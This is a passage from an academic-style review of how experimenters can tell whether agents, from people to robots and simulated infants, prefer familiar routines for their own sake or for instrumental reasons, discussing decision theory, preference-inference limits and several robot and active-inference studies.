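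*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) shows how bets can mislead an observer about someone's beliefs, using the example of a surgeon, Mr. Smith, whose wife needs a dangerous operation. He thinks it has an even chance of success, but if she dies, he will enjoy any sum of money half as much. A bet that pays $100 if the operation succeeds is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and one that pays $100 if it fails is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. An observer who assumes that he values money equally in both cases will conclude that he puts the chance of success at 2/3. His choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so the observer can't detect the mistake from them.

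In another version of the story, Mr. Smith would become more cautious after her death, so x dollars would be worth √x to him if she died and x if she survived. He can bet on her death, which has a 50% chance, or on an event that has a 10% chance and can occur only if she survives. With a prize of $100, he prefers the bet on the less likely event (0.1 × 100 = 10, against 0.5 × 10 = 5). With a prize of $9, he prefers the bet on her death (0.5 × 3 = 1.5, against 0.1 × 9 = 0.9). This reversal violates one of Savage's postulates. Changing the stakes can therefore expose some hidden differences in value, but not a difference that multiplies every prize by the same factor.

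Karni proves that choices satisfying Savage's postulates don't determine an agent's beliefs. But Karni also shows that beliefs can be recovered as unique probabilities in a richer setting, where an agent can receive information, take actions that affect what happens and bet on the outcome. For example, a patient might see the result of a cholesterol test, choose a diet and buy health insurance. This method needs its own axioms. One is that the strength of a preference between two sums of money, given a particular state of health, doesn't depend on the diet or the test.

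The proof also doesn't apply directly to routines, because Mr. Smith's utilities depend on the state of the world, whereas B's and C's depend on which procedure they use. We could treat "mug lifted by the rim" and "mug lifted by the handle" as different consequences, but Baccelli objects that redescribing consequences this way forces the agent to rank impossible options. One of them would be a handle grasp that ends with the mug lifted by the rim. The underlying difficulty is still the same, because choices depend on probability multiplied by utility, and many pairs of numbers have the same product.

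Baccelli favours a remedy that Karni and Schmeidler developed in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980). Mr. Smith also ranks imaginary prospects, such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded", with probabilities that the experimenter supplies. These rankings show how much money is worth to him in each state, so the experimenter can then work out his beliefs by comparing the rankings with his ordinary bets. However, real choices could not reveal all of these rankings, because some compare a prospect under one set of beliefs with a prospect under another. With routines, an experimenter can often make the comparison real by letting a random draw decide whether either procedure pays.

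Another problem with bets on an agent's own actions is that they can give the agent a reason to act differently. Baccelli describes an archer who can win $100 by missing a target. If he accepts the bet, he may expect to miss, or he may intend to. A person who bets that a new procedure will fail likewise has a reason to do it badly.

### Why simplicity is not enough

Savage's theory at least assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without assuming that the agent is rational. They split an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the agent's errors and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy.

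They prove that any reward function fits any policy if the planner is chosen to match. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. If a robot uses the rim grasp on every mug, for example, all of these pairs fit:

- a reward for lifted mugs, and a planner that picks the grasp it believes is most likely to work
- no reward for anything, and a planner that always uses the rim
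- a reward for using the rim, and a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward
- a penalty for using the rim, and a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The first explanation is instrumental. The second resembles an extreme repetition bias, and the third resembles a liking for the action itself. The fourth is absurd, but it predicts the same behaviour.

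Choosing the simplest pair can't tell us whether an agent wants what it pursues or wants the opposite and plans perversely. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They prove that the last three pairs in the list are among the simplest that fit, if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They also prove that reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to the program's length.

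Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones. They base this on the amount of detail in human biases and on disagreements about what is rational. They don't conclude that preferences are unknowable. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, which Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to shared assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient to infer preferences.

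The theorem applies to experiments too. Even if a policy specifies what the agent would do in every situation an experimenter might create, any reward function would still fit it. But an experiment can separate the explanations on a short list if each one includes an assumption about planning. Raising the stakes separates A from B because we assumed that both maximise expected utility. With a robot, an experimenter may also be able to read the objective from the code.

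### What each test predicts

The table shows how six interventions should affect an agent that has no other motives. The first four prediction columns cover how strongly the agent prefers the routine, and the last covers how attractive it finds a new alternative.

| Intervention | Instrumental | Ambiguity aversion | Familiarity motive | Repetition bias | Novelty motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
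| Disclose equal odds | Disappears | Disappears | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Raise the stakes tenfold | Grows tenfold | Grows tenfold | Stays the same size | Stays the same size | Stays the same size |
| Remove any later use of information | Grows or stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Expose the agent passively to the alternative's end state | Stays | Stays | Shrinks if the motive is for states | Stays | Shrinks if the motive is for states |
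| Force unrewarded repetition of the alternative | Stays | Stays | Shrinks if the motive is for actions | Shrinks | Shrinks if the motive is for actions |
| Devalue the outcome | Disappears | Disappears | Stays | Stays | Stays |

**Disclosing equal odds** removes both the instrumental reason for preferring the routine and the ambiguity, so it can't separate the instrumental explanation from ambiguity aversion. Proving that the alternative's success rate equals the agent's best estimate can separate them. Suppose an agent knows that its routine works 90% of the time and thinks the alternative works between 40% and 80% of the time, with 60% as its best estimate. The experimenter then proves that the rate is exactly 60%. The routine's advantage stays at 30 percentage points for an agent that uses its best estimate, but falls from 50 to 30 for an agent that considers the worst case.

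People may not believe the disclosed odds, or they may believe them in general but expect to carry out a new procedure badly. Skill doesn't affect the outcome of matched-odds bets, but these bets don't involve a practised procedure. An experimenter could have people carry out either the familiar procedure or a new one, and then let a random draw decide the payoff. The new procedure might still take more effort, so the experimenter would need to measure effort too.

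**Raising the stakes** has the same effect on instrumental and ambiguity-averse agents, because worst-case estimates also scale with the prize. The predicted tenfold increase depends on $10 being worth ten times as much as $1. If it is worth only three times as much, A's margin grows from 0.3 to 0.9, which is still easy to tell from B's. A more serious problem is that people may think harder when more is at stake. If this helps them resist a habit, their preference for the routine will shrink, whereas the table lists no change.

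**Removing any later use of information** mainly tests why an agent tries new things. When an agent is told that a choice is its last, new information has no value, so an agent that was exploring for later gain should return to its routine. An agent with a novelty motive should still want the alternative. Cockburn and colleagues' players did become more attracted to new machines as a visit ended, but this could be because they overestimated what those machines paid.

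People may try an unfamiliar option because they hope to use what they learn after the experiment, or because they enjoy finding out what happens. Experimenters can remove both reasons by telling people which choice is their last and hiding its result. If people still find the unfamiliar option attractive, its newness becomes a more plausible explanation.

**Passive exposure** changes how familiar a state is without giving the agent practice. Suppose the mug robot has seen 100 lifted mugs, 95 hanging by the rim and 5 by the handle, so its familiarity rewards are 0.95 and 0.05. If an operator shows it 90 pictures of mugs hanging by the handle, both rewards become 95/190 = 0.5 and the familiarity motive no longer favours the rim, but a reward for familiar actions would not change.

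Each picture shows a successful lift, so the robot might conclude that the handle grasp works well. To prevent this, the operator could show a robot the pictures without updating its estimates of success, or tell a person that the pictures were staged. Repeated exposure might also make a state seem safer to people, as Zajonc suggested.

**Forced repetition** does the reverse by giving the agent practice without information about the payoff. The robot could carry out the handle grasp 50 times with its load cells disconnected. It must not count the missing rewards as failures, or its estimate of the grasp will fall. It may also get better at the grasp, which would be an instrumental reason to use it more. With people, a null result would be hard to interpret, because Wagner and colleagues' data suggest that forced choices may not strengthen a repetition bias.

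**Devaluing the outcome** lowers the stakes to zero, so A's margin becomes 0 while B's stays at 0.3. The agent should have to choose between the two procedures, with no option to stop, because B might stop if the effort outweighs the 0.3. As in any devaluation test, partial devaluation or a stored value can also keep an agent with its routine.

None of the six interventions separates a motive for familiar actions from a repetition bias. These explanations should make different predictions when the agent plans ahead. An agent that values a practised action has a reason to seek opportunities to perform it, and perhaps even to pay for them. A pure repetition bias affects the agent only once the action is available. An experimenter could therefore let people choose between a room that offers only the routine and one that offers only the alternative. People who have never made this choice before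 would have no habit of entering either room.

### Holding the other reasons constant

In *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, Mistry and Liljeholm (2016) used a choice between rooms to test a different motive, a preference for control over outcomes. In their first experiment, 24 students imagined playing four slot machines that paid out coloured tokens. Two machines gave green tokens 70% of the time and red ones 30% of the time. The other two had the same odds but gave blue tokens instead of green. In each round, a student chose between two rooms with two machines each, then played six times in the chosen room.

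Some rooms had two identical machines, so it didn't matter which one the student played. Others had one of each kind, so the student could influence which colour came up. Mistry and Liljeholm call the difference between the machines' outcome probabilities instrumental divergence. They measure it by comparing each machine's probabilities, P₁ and P₂, with the average of the two, M:

divergence = ½ Σ P₁ log₂(P₁ / M) + ½ Σ P₂ log₂(P₂ / M)

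The sums run over the three colours. The divergence is 0 bits for identical machines and 0.7 bits for a mixed room.

In the main comparison, blue and green tokens were worth $2 and red ones $1, so every machine paid 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = $1.70 on average. Every machine's outcome also had the same entropy, a measure of unpredictability, of 0.88 bits, so neither expected payoff nor a taste for unpredictability could explain a preference for one room. So that students would know all the machines equally well, Mistry and Liljeholm had them play each one ten times beforehand, with tokens appearing in exactly the right proportions and no money values shown. Students repeated this training until they could estimate every probability to within 0.2.

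Students chose the mixed room significantly more often than chance, but they might have liked its variety, since it offered three colours instead of two. In a second experiment, with another 24 students, a computer played in one of the two rooms, alternating between its machines. A mixed room still produced more colours when the computer played, but the student had no control. Students showed no preference for a mixed room played by the computer over a room with identical machines that they could play themselves. They also preferred playing to watching more strongly when both rooms were mixed than when both had identical machines. These differences were statistically significant, but only narrowly (p values of about 0.03 and 0.04).

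This is a good model for research on routines because Mistry and Liljeholm matched the main competing reasons, checked what people believed and ran a second experiment on the reason they hadn't matched. Their evidence that control has intrinsic value is less secure. The token values changed every three to five rounds, always after students had chosen a room. If blue tokens fell to $1 and red ones rose to $3, the machines that gave green tokens would pay $2.30 on average and the others $1.60. A student in a mixed room could then switch to the better machine, while one in a room with identical machines would average $2.30 or $1.60 depending on luck. Anyone who expected such changes had a financial reason to want control, and the computer-played rooms removed that reason along with the control. Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference might weaken or disappear if token values stayed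 fixed.

They also tested rounds in which the token values already differed when students chose a room. Students clearly preferred a mixed room to two poor machines, but had no significant preference between a mixed room and two good ones. Mistry and Liljeholm take this as a sign that students gave up money for control. But they valued a mixed room at $1.95, the average of its two machines, when a student could earn $2.30 by always playing the better one. A student who cared only about money would therefore prefer the mixed room to two poor machines and be indifferent between the mixed room and two good ones, which is roughly what happened. (The money was imaginary throughout, although the students did respond to differences in its amount.)

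A version for routines could avoid these problems by keeping the payoffs fixed. People would practise one procedure many times and another only enough to do it reliably. A random draw would give both the same chance of paying, and the experimenter would check that people believed this and found both equally easy. They would then choose between two rooms, one for each procedure. If they paid to enter the room with the practised procedure, a repetition bias alone couldn't explain it. If they paid just as much to watch a computer carry out that procedure, they would seem to value familiar sights more than familiar actions.

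Instrumental divergence also matters for devaluation tests. Mistry and Liljeholm cite an earlier experiment in which people responded more to devaluation when each action had its own outcome. The rim and handle grasps have the same outcome, a lifted mug, so people might persist with a grasp after devaluation partly because they have little reason to think about outcomes. An experimenter could check this by having each grasp deliver the mug to a different place.

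### Why the agent has the motive

Even if these tests show that an agent values well-practised actions for their own sake, it may have this motive because the motive was useful to its designer or ancestors, like Barto's evolved rewards. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) found that, even in simple problems, many reward functions led to better results than rewarding the agent directly for the task.

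A made-up example shows how a designer looking for the most useful reward function could choose one with a familiarity motive. The designer wants a robot to lift as many objects as possible. Its routine grasp works 80% of the time in every warehouse. For each object, a neural network also suggests a new grasp and estimates its chance of success at either 0.5 or 0.9, equally often. The robot relies on these estimates, which are accurate in some warehouses. In others, every new grasp has a 70% chance of success, whatever the estimate.

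| Robot's objective | Success where estimates are worthless | Success where estimates are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifted objects only | 75% | 85% |
| Lifted objects, plus 0.15 for using the practised grasp | 80% | 80% |

Without the bonus, the robot tries the new grasp whenever the network rates it at 0.9. With the bonus, the routine scores 0.95, so the robot always uses it. If the estimates are worthless in more than half of the warehouses, the robot with the bonus lifts more objects on average, so a designer with no interest in familiarity would still choose it. But the robot's own objective rewards familiarity, and in a warehouse with accurate estimates the robot will give up five successful lifts in every hundred to keep to its routine.

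The motive is therefore intrinsic to the robot and instrumental for its designer, and the two claims need different evidence. An experimenter can test what the robot values now by proving to it that both grasps have equal odds and checking whether it still prefers the routine. The experimenter would test why it has that motive by repeating the designer's search with a different mix of warehouses. If accurate estimates are common enough in the new mix, the search should stop selecting the bonus. A robot that already has the bonus would still prefer its routine, because the new search doesn't change its objective.

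## What experiments with robots and learned controllers show

A robot's builder can inspect its objective, which nobody can do with a person or a rat. The builder can also remove one part and see which behaviour disappears, a procedure called ablation. Experiments with artificial agents show that an agent needs little to keep to what it knows, and that some of the most cautious robots have no preference for familiarity itself.

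### Slowing down in unfamiliar places

A robot learning to avoid obstacles has to hit some of them first, and slow collisions do less damage. Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, applied this idea to a quadrotor and a radio-controlled car. Several neural networks, each trained on a different sample of the robot's experience, predicted whether a planned movement would end in a collision. When the networks disagreed, the controller treated the risk as higher than their average prediction. It also penalized fast collisions more than slow ones, so the robot slowed down.

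Suppose a robot gains one point for each metre per second of speed and loses 5 × speed² × risk, where risk is the estimated chance of a collision plus the uncertainty of that estimate. In a corridor it knows, the estimate is 0.05 and the uncertainty is 0.02, so its best speed is about 1.4 metres per second. In a new corridor with the same estimate but an uncertainty of 0.20, its best speed is 0.4 metres per second. A robot that ignored the uncertainty would drive at 2 metres per second in both.

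Kahn and colleagues reported that their robots moved cautiously in unfamiliar surroundings and sped up as their predictions became more certain. This applies the uncertainty penalty from offline learning to speed, but it gives the robot no reason to return to a corridor it knows. If someone padded the walls and set the collision penalty to zero, the robot would drive at full speed in familiar and unfamiliar corridors, as the instrumental explanation predicts.

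Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, gave their robot a safe routine to fall back on. One neural network predicted collisions from camera images. Another, an autoencoder, compressed each image and tried to reconstruct it. Autoencoders are bad at reconstructing images unlike those they trained on, so a poor reconstruction marked the scene as novel. The robot then switched to the safe routine, which was slower but didn't depend on the learned predictions. In familiar kinds of surroundings, it relied on the first network and drove about 50% faster than with the safe routine.

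Here novelty itself triggers the routine, although the purpose is still to avoid crashes. The robot falls back on its routine in a new building even if the first network would have worked well there. If someone trained only the autoencoder on pictures of the new building, the robot would stop using its routine there, although it had learned nothing about collisions in that building. An experimenter using the passive-exposure test could therefore wrongly conclude that the robot likes familiar states.

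Rayyes (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation learning for real robot applications*, writes that researchers had demonstrated most methods based on motives like curiosity only in simulation, because the methods need many trials and real hardware wears out. Huang and colleagues (2019) did work with a real robot, using a penalty based on surprise to stop it from applying high forces while it learned.

Another method, which Rayyes helped to develop, makes robots return to skills they have begun to lose. Learning new movements changes the robot's model and can make older movements less accurate, so the robot monitors where its performance is getting worse and practises there again. It leaves a new task for an old one because it is forgetting the old one, though an observer might think it prefers familiar tasks. If the old skill stayed accurate, the robot would not have this reason to return to it.

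### A robot that reaches for a sticker

To see what a liking for the familiar does by itself, an experimenter has to remove the other reasons for acting. Kim and colleagues did this with a simulated infant that has a sticker on its arm. The infant chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which in their version is approximately

G = −E[log p(oᴱ)] − E[log p(oᴵ)] − (expected information gain) − (variety of actions)

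The first term covers observations that the agent has to keep near a fixed target to survive, such as its battery level. The second, the familiarity term, covers other sensations, such as touches on the arm. In this term, p(oᴵ) is the self-prior, the agent's record of how often it has had each sensation. The third term rewards plans that should teach the agent something about the state of the world, and the last rewards a varied choice of actions. Kim and colleagues left out the first term, so the infant had no external goal.

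In the simpler version of the experiment, the infant's right hand can be in any of five positions, numbered 0 to 4. Its left arm lies under positions 1, 2 and 3, with a touch sensor at each. The three sensors have 8 on/off combinations, so there are 5 × 8 = 40 possible observations. At each step the hand moves left, moves right or stays still. The infant plans four steps ahead, so it compares 3⁴ = 81 plans, and it is more likely to choose a plan with a lower score.

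At first, the self-prior gave all 40 observations the same probability, and the infant didn't react to a sticker. The infant then moved its hand at random for 10,000 steps with no sticker on the arm. During this time it felt touch only where its hand was on the arm. A simulated caregiver then put a sticker at position 1, which kept the sensor there on wherever the hand was. The infant moved its hand to position 1, and then to position 3 when the caregiver moved the sticker there.

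Next, the infant made another 20,000 random steps with the sticker at position 3. Afterwards it no longer consistently reached for a sticker there, but it still reached for one at position 1.

To see why, suppose the hand spends equal time in each position and the count for every observation starts at 1. The table gives the surprise of what the infant feels, and the infant tries to keep that surprise low.

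| Situation | Hand on the sticker | Hand elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker at 1, after 10,000 steps without a sticker | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Sticker at 3, after 20,000 more steps with it there | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Sticker at 1, after the same 20,000 steps | 2.7 | 10.3 |

When the hand covers the sticker, the infant feels a single touch where its hand is, as it has thousands of times before. With the hand anywhere else, it feels a touch that its hand isn't causing. If the hand starts at position 4 and the sticker is at position 1, a plan to move left three times and then stay has a total surprise of 21.7 over the four steps, compared with 36.9 for not moving.

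After the long period with the sticker at position 3, a touch there has become normal wherever the hand is, so reaching for it gains only 0.4 per step. Kim and colleagues describe the remaining difference between plans as negligible. On these assumptions, the gain is ln(1 + *a*/*b*), where *a* is the number of steps without the sticker and *b* is the number with it. An infant with 100,000 earlier steps without the sticker, instead of 10,000, would still gain 1.8 per step after the same 20,000 steps with it, so a longer history without the sticker makes the old state harder to replace.

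The design leaves very little room for other explanations. Touching the sticker served no other goal, so an instrumental explanation doesn't work. The infant also couldn't be reaching in order to learn, because Kim and colleagues had given it fixed and accurate models of how its movements and sensations worked, which made the information-gain term zero for every plan. This makes it a cleaner test than the one with Pepper, whose planning score still included information gain. Repetition bias doesn't explain the reaching either, because the infant had moved at random and had no habit of going to position 1.

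A reward for novelty would have produced the opposite behaviour. With the sticker newly placed at position 1, every hand position except 1 gives an observation the infant has never had, so an agent with a count-based bonus for these 40 observations would keep its hand off the sticker. But most people who watched a baby reach for a new sticker would probably call it curious, because the sticker is new even though the sensation of covering it with a hand is familiar. We therefore have to know what the agent counts before we can say whether it is seeking novelty or familiarity.

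### The same infant with learned models

In a second version, Kim and colleagues let the infant learn its own model of the world. The infant had a touch-sensitive forearm with 80 × 30 sensors, and could turn its right shoulder and elbow and raise or lower its hand. Neural networks learned how movements changed sensations, and another network learned the self-prior. The sticker came off if the hand stayed on it for ten steps in a row.

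After 2,000 episodes of training, the infant reached for the sticker, kept touching it and eventually removed it. Expected free energy fell when the hand arrived and was lowest once the sticker was gone. The infant also reached for the sticker when its hand began away from the arm. Touch alone can't explain this, since a sticker and a hand both produce a single touch, so the self-prior must have combined touch with the position of the hand. On the way, the hand sometimes caused a second touch, which was even less familiar, but the infant kept reaching. An agent trained with SMiRL similarly gave up some familiarity at first to gain more later when it searched for a safe room.

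The results cover 64 tests, with eight trained infants in eight environments each. The evidence for a pure familiarity motive is weaker here because the infants learned their models instead of starting with perfect ones, so the information-gain term could have contributed to the results.

Kim and colleagues also partly chose what counted as familiar. Half of the training episodes included a sticker, and the infant learned how the world works from all of them. But the self-prior learned from a selection of episodes in which only about 5% included one. If it had learned from all the episodes, stickers would have been quite ordinary. Because the share was fixed at about 5%, this version also couldn't show the infant gradually getting used to a sticker, as the simpler version did.

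### Taking curiosity out

Other researchers have removed the opposite motive, the reward for information. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with three levers to explain what this reward adds. One outer lever increases the player's winnings and the other reduces them, but the player doesn't know which is which. The middle lever pays nothing but shows which outer lever is better. After pulling an outer lever, the player can't switch to the other.

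An agent that compares fixed sequences of pulls by their average payoff has no reason to explore, because every sequence averages zero. It pulls the middle lever only by chance. Adding information gain to its score makes the middle lever the most attractive first choice.

But whether removing the information term stops an agent from exploring depends on how the agent plans. Suppose it has three pulls, and the outer levers pay +1 and −1 each time. An agent that can plan to react to what it learns will pull the middle lever first to find out which outer lever wins, then pull that one twice, for a total of 2. It explores only for the money, so it would still explore without the information term. Friston and colleagues make a related point about their "sophisticated" agent, which predicts what it will believe after each move. For such an agent, the middle lever is attractive partly because of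 the good choices it makes possible.

A much larger experiment used simulated robots that learned to follow spoken commands. In *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2026), each robot had two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a camera with 16 × 16 pixels. Each command, such as to touch the top of the yellow pillar, combined one of six verbs, one of six colours and one of five shapes, which gives 180 possible commands. The robots trained on 60 of them and were tested on the other 120.

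The objective rewarded the robots for carrying out the command, varying their movements and being curious. The curiosity reward was an information-gain bonus for changes in the robot's internal description of its situation. Tinker and colleagues compared three levels of this reward. One group of ten robots received none, another received it for what they saw and felt, and a third also received it for what they heard from a tutor, who named whatever goal the robot had just achieved, even if the command had been for something else.

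Performance improved with each level of curiosity. After 60,000 rounds of training, the fully curious robots succeeded on 85.1% of the commands they hadn't trained on, compared with 41% for the robots without curiosity. But when Tinker and colleagues trained the robots without curiosity for another 60,000 rounds, their success rate rose to 80.8%, so curiosity mainly made learning faster. If the experiment had stopped at 60,000 rounds, we might have concluded that the robots couldn't learn to generalise well without curiosity.

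The robots without curiosity still had reasons to explore, since they earned rewards for varied movements and for completed commands. And because all the robots had a task, their success rates are weak evidence about curiosity as an end in itself. Better evidence comes from the middle of training, when the curious robots often seemed to play with the objects without achieving the goal.

The same experiment shows how a lack of skill can look like a preference for routine. Early on, the fully curious robots could carry out the commands they had trained on but mostly failed on new combinations of the same words. They hadn't yet learned to carry out the new commands, but an observer might have thought they preferred the practised ones.

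Tinker and colleagues also swapped the meanings of two commands. To succeed at "watch magenta pillar", for example, a robot had to go near the green pole. Nine of the ten robots got better at the swapped commands, then worse, then better again. In the middle period, a robot would respond to a swapped command as it did to other "watch" commands, although this earned no reward. The robot seems to have been applying a general rule too widely, although its behavior looks like a habit. The evidence comes from one robot's internal representations, which grouped the swapped command with the other "watch" commands at that stage and later with the correct group.

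### When an untried plan scores better

Removing a novelty term from the objective won't remove all of an agent's attraction to untried options if another part of the objective has the same effect. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, found this in a 3 × 3 grid where agents had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. The agents knew where they were but had to learn what each movement did. They had 200 attempts and compared 256 four-step plans, six of which led to the goal.

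Some agents had only the final square as their goal, while others had an intermediate goal for every step. In each group, ten agents had "hard" goals, which put nearly all the preference on one square, and ten had "soft" goals, which also gave some weight to nearby squares.

The agents with hard goals for every step quickly formed a routine. From the eighth attempt on, all ten reached the goal every time and kept to a single route. They did so because their goals specified that exact route, not because they had any motive to repeat themselves. They also learned less about how the grid worked. The agents with only a final goal were slower and less reliable, and their success rate dropped sharply at around the fiftieth attempt, but they eventually discovered all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that these agents might cope better if something blocked a route.

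The drop was odd because the agents had begun to favour plans that didn't lead to the goal. Torresan and colleagues traced this to the part of expected free energy known as risk, which measures how far the squares that the agent expects to visit are from the ones it prefers. Suppose an agent puts a preference of 0.92 on the goal and 0.01 on each of the other eight squares. For each step, the risk is

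- 0.08 if the agent is certain to be at the goal
- 4.6 if it is certain to be on another square
- 1.9 if it has no idea where it will be.

A practised route to the goal spends three steps on other squares before it arrives, so its total risk is 3 × 4.6 + 0.08 = 13.9. An untried plan, where the outcome of every step is unknown, has a total risk of 4 × 1.9 = 7.6. On this measure, the agent should choose the untried plan even though it knows a route that works. If the agent instead has a goal for every step, the practised route's total risk is 4 × 0.08 = 0.3, well below that of the untried plan.

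Torresan and colleagues call this an implicit drive to explore. It comes from a term meant to represent the agent's goals, so it would remain even without the terms labelled novelty. Uncertainty about an outcome improves a plan's score here, which reverses the rule that made Kahn's robots slow down. Another part of the agents' calculation limited the harm by penalising plans with uncertain results. The agents also chose each movement by adding up its support from all 256 plans, which kept one badly scored plan from determining the choice.

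### Scenic and dull routes

If changing which of two routes is familiar also changes which one an agent chooses, familiarity must affect the choice. Sanyal (2026), in *ReCoN-Ipsundrum*, ran this test with simple simulated agents. The agents could reach a goal by either of two equally safe routes, a scenic one with varied features or a dull, uniform one. The experiment was about the philosophical idea that conscious creatures enjoy sensations for their own sake, so Sanyal had to separate that enjoyment from an attraction to novelty.

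The agents first walked one or both routes under a fixed script, and a memory recorded their visits. They then chose freely, with a bonus for whichever route they had visited less. Sanyal measured how much more often they took the scenic route when the dull route was familiar than when the scenic route was familiar.

Agents without a simulated emotional state had a difference of 0.07, or seven percentage points (95% interval −0.02 to 0.16). Agents with such a state, which tracked how pleasant and how arousing a route was, had a difference of 0.01 (interval 0.00 to 0.03). Sanyal describes the first group as sensitive to novelty and the second as stable.

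The results are too uncertain to support such a clear contrast. The first interval includes zero and contains all of the second, so the two groups may not differ. Each group had only about 20 random seeds, and Sanyal acknowledges that some intervals in the study are wide. The code also confirms that some agents' score included a novelty bonus, so novelty should have had some effect on them. A result this close to zero mostly shows that the test was too weak, or the bonus too small, for that effect to be detected.

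The second group's preference was stable because scenery raised the agents' predicted pleasantness from 0.88 to 0.91 and lowered their predicted arousal from 0.32 to 0.24. With Sanyal's weights, that adds 2.0 × 0.03 + 1.2 × 0.08, or about 0.16, to the scenic route's score, however familiar the route is. The agents without emotions got no such benefit because their design cut off pleasant input at zero. Sanyal acknowledges that the preference reflects these design choices.

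The control could still be useful in better-powered experiments if it separated familiar sights from familiar movements. Walking a route makes both familiar, so an experimenter could show some agents a recording of the route and have others walk it blindfolded.

### An early robot that asked for comfort

Long before most of these experiments, engineers had built robots that switched between exploring and seeking reassurance. In *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot*, Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero (2014) placed a small humanoid robot, Nao, in front of a table of coloured toys. It could step sideways to see the toys from seven positions and was programmed to memorise what it saw.

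The robot's arousal rose when its memory recalled a scene badly or had to change a lot to fit the scene. At low arousal, the robot moved on to look for something new. At medium arousal, it stayed and kept learning. At high arousal, it looked around for a person, and seeing a face or being touched on the head lowered its arousal. This one mechanism produced both exploration and retreat. The design follows Berlyne's theory of arousal.

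In earlier work with a robot dog, Hiolle and colleagues compared a "needy" robot with an "independent" one. The needy robot asked for help more often, and people preferred it. The robots differed in how long comfort lasted, and the needy robot's comfort faded sooner. Suppose the comfort from a pat starts at 1 and has no effect below 0.1. It is gone in four steps if half of it remains after each step, but lasts for 45 if 95% remains. An observer might well conclude that new things frighten the needy robot more, although both robots respond to novelty in the same way.

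When a robot like this asks for comfort, it accepts any face, including one it has never seen, so it isn't seeking what is familiar. In an even earlier experiment, the robot dog had learned everything in its surroundings by the end of each run. Its arousal stayed low, and it kept turning quickly in search of something new. Hiolle and colleagues describe this as a bored state.

### What an ablation leaves open

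An ablation, in which one part of an agent is removed or switched off, can show that the part was necessary for a behaviour in that agent and under those conditions. Sometimes the design almost guarantees the result. Sanyal gave some agents a feedback loop that made a sensation last after its cause had gone, then switched the loop off. The lasting response shrank by 20% in one version and 28% in another, while agents that had never had the loop were unaffected. Sanyal accepts the criticism that this is partly circular, since the loop was there to make sensations last. Removing it confirms that the program works as intended but shows little about what makes sensations last in an animal.

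Likewise, in the sticker experiment, Kim and colleagues wrote a familiarity term into the infant's objective, so it isn't surprising that the infant acted to restore a familiar sensation. But nobody had programmed the infant to reach. Reaching followed from the familiarity term, so the experiment shows that a liking for the familiar is enough to produce purposeful behaviour.

Ablations can also miss a motive. A hypothetical mug robot correctly expects the handle grasp to work 95% of the time and the rim grasp 86% of the time. A familiarity bonus adds 0.15 to the rim's score and a repetition bias adds another 0.15, so the rim scores 1.16 and the handle 0.95. If we remove either one, the rim still wins with 1.01. Someone who tested only one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, but removing both makes the robot switch to the handle.

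Arguing from a built agent to a natural one is even harder. Kim and colleagues suggest that premature babies lie more calmly in a nest because its edges restore sensations they knew in the womb. They also suggest that a toddler who opens a cupboard for an adult with full hands may be correcting an unusual scene, since adults normally open the door themselves. Both ideas are possible, but the nest may simply support the baby's limbs, and the toddler may want to help. We can't tell from a simulated infant with a self-prior which explanation is right, because we could equally well build one with a drive to help, and it would open the door too.

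### Testing an agent of unknown design

In all of these robot and simulation studies, the experimenters knew the agent's objective and had usually written it. None tested whether an outsider could have worked it out. Schmied and colleagues came closer with their language models, since nobody had written a preference for common actions into them, but they were looking for copying and greediness, not a preference for familiar things.

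A suitable experiment would need two teams. The first would build 60 controllers for the mug robot, ten for each of six designs: purely instrumental, ambiguity-averse, preferring familiar states, preferring familiar actions, biased towards repetition, and preferring novelty. It would adjust them so that each initially used the rim grasp on about nine mugs in ten. The second team would know the six designs but not which controller had which. To identify a controller's design, the team could give the controller conclusive evidence of the odds, change the stakes, show it pictures of lifted mugs, make it practise the handle grasp or let it choose between rooms.

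Guessing would get about ten of the 60 right. If the second team did much better than that, it would show that the tests can identify motives in agents of these kinds. If the team repeatedly confused two designs, we would know which pair needs a better test. The first team should also include some controllers with two motives and some with a motive that isn't on the list, and the second team should be allowed to answer "none of these". Otherwise the second team could score well by picking the least bad option, which wouldn't help with an agent whose motives nobody has listed.

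The teams could then try the tests on a controller that had learned by imitating human operators. Its training would reward it for matching their movements without giving it their reasons. The operators may have grasped the rim because it worked, because they distrusted other grasps, or because nobody had shown them another one. The controller might have learned any of these reasons or none.

Even a very good score on the 60 known controllers wouldn't guarantee the right answer for the new one. The tests rely on the new controller turning its motives into actions in roughly the same way as the others, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that its behaviour alone can't confirm that it does. The experimenters would also have to examine its network. If they thought the controller liked familiar states, for instance, they could look for a signal that tracks how often it has seen each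 state, change that signal directly, and check whether its choice of grasp changed as predicted.
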